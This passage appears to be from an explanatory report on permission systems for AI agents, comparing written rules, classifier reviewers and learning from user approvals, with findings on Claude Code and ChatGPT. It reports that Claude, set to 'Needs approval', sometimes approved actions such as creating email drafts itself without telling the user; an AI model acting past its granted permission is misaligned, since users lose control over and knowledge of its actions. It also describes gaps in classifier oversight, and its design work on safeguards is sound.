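Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, for systems in which users have their own permissions. They also tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. For each proposal, they recorded how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into a policy and how it enforces that policy.

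Twelve proposals try to spare the user effort. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, five predict a policy from the task or its context, and one, by Wu and colleagues, learns from the user's earlier decisions. Twelve proposals enforce their policies without relying on a language model's judgment, and eleven state their policies formally. No proposal does all three. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write but hard to enforce exactly, and systems that can enforce rules exactly tend to require more work from the user.

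Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. This is a serious gap for any system that learns from a few answers, since some of what it infers will be wrong.

The commercial agents did better on later changes but tended either to ask very often or to hand decisions to an automatic reviewer that users could hardly see or control. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. ChatGPT required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and users could not grant it in advance. These products change fast, and OpenAI's approval card now has an "Always allow" button for some accounts, so the findings describe the products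 as they were in the summer of 2026.

The main approaches compare roughly as follows:

| Approach | Effort for the user | Can the user see why the agent acted? | Can the user change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | High, and attention fades | Yes | Yes, one action at a time |
| Written rules | Some at the start, then every "ask" | Yes, if software enforces the rule exactly | Yes, if the product allows editing |
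| Shared reviewer | Very little | Rarely | Only if it accepts personal rules |
| Learning from answers | A few queries | Only if the agent shows what it inferred | Only if it also discounts the old answers |

A user may learn little from a shared reviewer. In most sessions, Claude Code's auto mode gives only "Blocked by classifier" as its reason for a block. The user can still find the command in the conversation and work out what was wrong, but that takes programming knowledge. Mara would need an explanation such as "This would send your address to someone you haven't written to before".

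### Putting them together

Rules, reviewers and learning fail in different cases, which is a good reason to combine them. Rules suit the few things a person is sure about. A reviewer suits dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Learning suits the remaining decisions, which are safe enough to delegate but which people would make differently.

Claude Code already combines written rules with a reviewer, which is a classifier. A user who wants to approve every change before it leaves their computer can add an "ask" rule for the push command, and the classifier can't override it. A "deny" rule is stronger because it blocks the action even if the user asks for it in conversation. Users can also tell the agent "don't push until I review". The classifier treats this as a limit, but the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a written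 rule for any limit that must last.

Rules that restrict the agent should be applied before the reviewer, so that the reviewer cannot loosen them. Rules that permit actions are safer after it. Claude Code lets narrow "allow" rules skip the classifier, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a command covered by such a rule can still contain a destructive detail that nobody foresaw. Users can instead turn on a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

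For Mara's assistant, the order could be:

1. If a "never" rule covers the action, don't take it.
2. If the reviewer finds it dangerous, look for a safer way or ask Mara.
3. If an "ask" rule covers it, ask.
4. Otherwise, use what Mara's answers suggest to decide whether to act or ask.

With this order, nothing the assistant infers from Mara's approvals can loosen a rule or bypass the reviewer. The drawback is more false alarms. If the rules, the reviewer and the learned preferences each independently held up 5 percent of the actions she would have welcomed, together they would hold up about 14 percent.

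Learning can also help people write better rules. Claude Code has a command that looks at a user's project and the commands from recent sessions, then drafts a list of the places and services the reviewer should trust. The user can accept or discard the whole draft and edit single entries afterwards. Someone in a hurry may accept everything, so an assistant for Mara should offer one rule at a time. The command's draft covers only which places are safe, but an assistant could draft rules in the same way about which decisions the user wants to keep.

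Yan suggests something similar for people who choose "ask". An interface could show them in advance which actions will trigger queries, and later use their answers to propose a narrower rule. Someone who keeps approving messages to the same person could allow those and still be asked about messages to anyone new. People would then commit to a rule after seeing some cases, which is easier than doing so beforehand.

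In Yan's study, "ask" rules produced about 11 queries per person in a single simulated day, more than Mara has answered. An assistant could learn a lot from that many answers if people gave them carefully. But people who wrote rules often approved the kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out, so the assistant should watch for such contradictions. If Mara once said that it should never read her private messages and then approves a request to read them, it shouldn't treat the approval as a new preference. It could ask whether she has changed her mind or is making a one-time exception.
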